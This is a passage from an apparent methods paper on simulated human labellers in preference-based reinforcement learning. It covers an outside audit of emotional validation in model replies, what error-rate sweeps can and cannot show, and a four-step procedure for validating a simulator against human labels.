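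The paper proposes an audit that outsiders could run. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures how quickly and strongly a model's replies validate the user's feelings. If distressed labellers influenced the model, the effect should be concentrated in the emotional prompts, whereas general training for a warm tone should affect all the prompts more evenly.

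That pattern could have other causes, including a deliberate choice by the developer, so the audit cannot show that labellers' distress produced it. A direct test would require records of what each labeller saw and when, which AI companies and their contractors hold. Researchers could also run an experiment in which the same people judge equivalent pairs after neutral and after distressing material, although this would need ethical review.

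### What a simulation can and cannot establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. AlpacaFarm, for example, showed that random errors by simulated labellers are enough to produce overoptimisation. Finding out whether that mechanism is also the main cause when people do the labelling requires human data.

Simulations are also useful for comparing methods, because every method can receive the same labels and experimenters can easily repeat runs. AlpacaFarm's evidence supports this use, but a comparison is less trustworthy when one method's assumptions match the simulated labeller's design, as in RIME's tests with randomly flipped labels. Testing each method with several kinds of labeller, including some that violate its assumptions, makes the comparison more trustworthy.

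A sweep can measure how performance changes with each kind of error. Its results are conditional, such as "if 30% of labels are wrong at random, this learner's success rate falls to 22%." A team can use them to identify which errors would be most damaging, and so which to measure in its own labellers.

A sweep over error rates in simulated labellers doesn't measure how often people make those errors, because the experimenter chose both the rate and the type of error. Even a thousand runs with ε = 0.1 are no evidence that people are wrong 10% of the time.

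For the same reason, a team cannot work out from a simulation alone how many human labels to buy. Christiano and colleagues needed one to two times as many human labels as simulated ones, depending on the robotics task. On the standing task in Metcalf and colleagues' study, more human labels might not have closed the gap at all if people's standards differed from those built into the programmed reward.

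Simulations are least informative about tasks with no true reward, which are the main reason for using human feedback. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give. They could judge the result only by watching it. To simulate the labeller, they would first have had to write a reward function for backflips, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary.

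### A procedure for validating a simulated labeller

A simulated labeller is more credible if it can predict the result of training on human labels before anyone has seen that result. No study described here has done this in full, although AlpacaFarm comes close. Such a prediction could be tested in four steps.

To measure how human error varies with difficulty, the team needs pairs with trustworthy answers, either from a task that a program can check or from careful judgements made with more time and better tools. It should group the pairs by how much the two outputs differ in quality and measure the error rate in each group. With 200 independent labels in a group and an error rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Some pairs should go to several people, to show whether their errors coincide, and some should go to the same person twice, to check consistency.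 If the team also records the length of each response and how long the labeller has been working, it can look for systematic errors and changes over time.

**The team can fit the simulator to those errors.** B-Pref's teachers are a convenient starting point because a researcher can combine them. Lee and colleagues suggested that estimating a teacher's irrationality could also make learning more efficient, but left this to future work. For example, the team might find the following error rates.

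| Difference in true reward | People | Stochastic teacher, β = 1 | Mistake teacher, ε = 0.25 | Both, β = 1 and ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42% | 40% | 25% | 42% |
| 1.4 | 24% | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 25% | 8% |

The stochastic teacher makes too few mistakes on easy pairs, while the mistake teacher makes far too many on easy pairs and too few on hard ones. A simulator that combines the two fits all three groups. If the groups are equally large, all three simulators have overall error rates between 20% and 25%, so the overall rate alone would hardly distinguish them.

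A simulator can match people's error rates at each level of difficulty and still fail to reproduce a bias in their errors. If people's mistakes on hard pairs nearly all favour the longer response, the simulator's mistakes should too. Simulated labellers who make errors independently will also produce a majority vote that is too accurate if people tend to be wrong on the same pairs.

The team should now fix the simulator's settings and write down a prediction, with a range, for a training outcome such as the policy's win rate after 2,000 labels or the value of K at which its true reward peaks. The team must not have tuned the simulator to reproduce this outcome, as AlpacaFarm did with its flip rate. The team should also record what simpler simulators predict. If a simulator that makes no errors gives the same prediction as the fitted one, the outcome cannot show that modelling human errors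 was worthwhile.

The team then tests the prediction by training the system on labels from people who did not take part in the first step. It should score the policy with an evaluator that does not share the labellers' biases, and repeat both the labelling and the training. Christiano and colleagues had one human run per task, and the other studies each used a single set or pool of human labels, so none of them measured how much the outcome would change with fresh labels.

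Repeating the labelling is affordable for a small experiment. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for their 10,000 human labels and $242 for people to evaluate each model. At those prices, five separate sets of labels and five evaluations would cost about $16,200, not including computing.

If the prediction fails, the type of failure would help show what the simulator can be used for. If the simulator ranks methods correctly but overstates their gains, it may still be good enough for choosing a method. If it predicts the early gains but misses the peak, it probably lacks a labelling error that the policy learned to exploit, and the team can look for that error in the outputs that the reward model overrated. If the prediction succeeds, the team can use the simulator to explore other label budgets for the same task and similar labellers. The team would need new human data before relying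 on the simulator for a different task or a much more capable policy.
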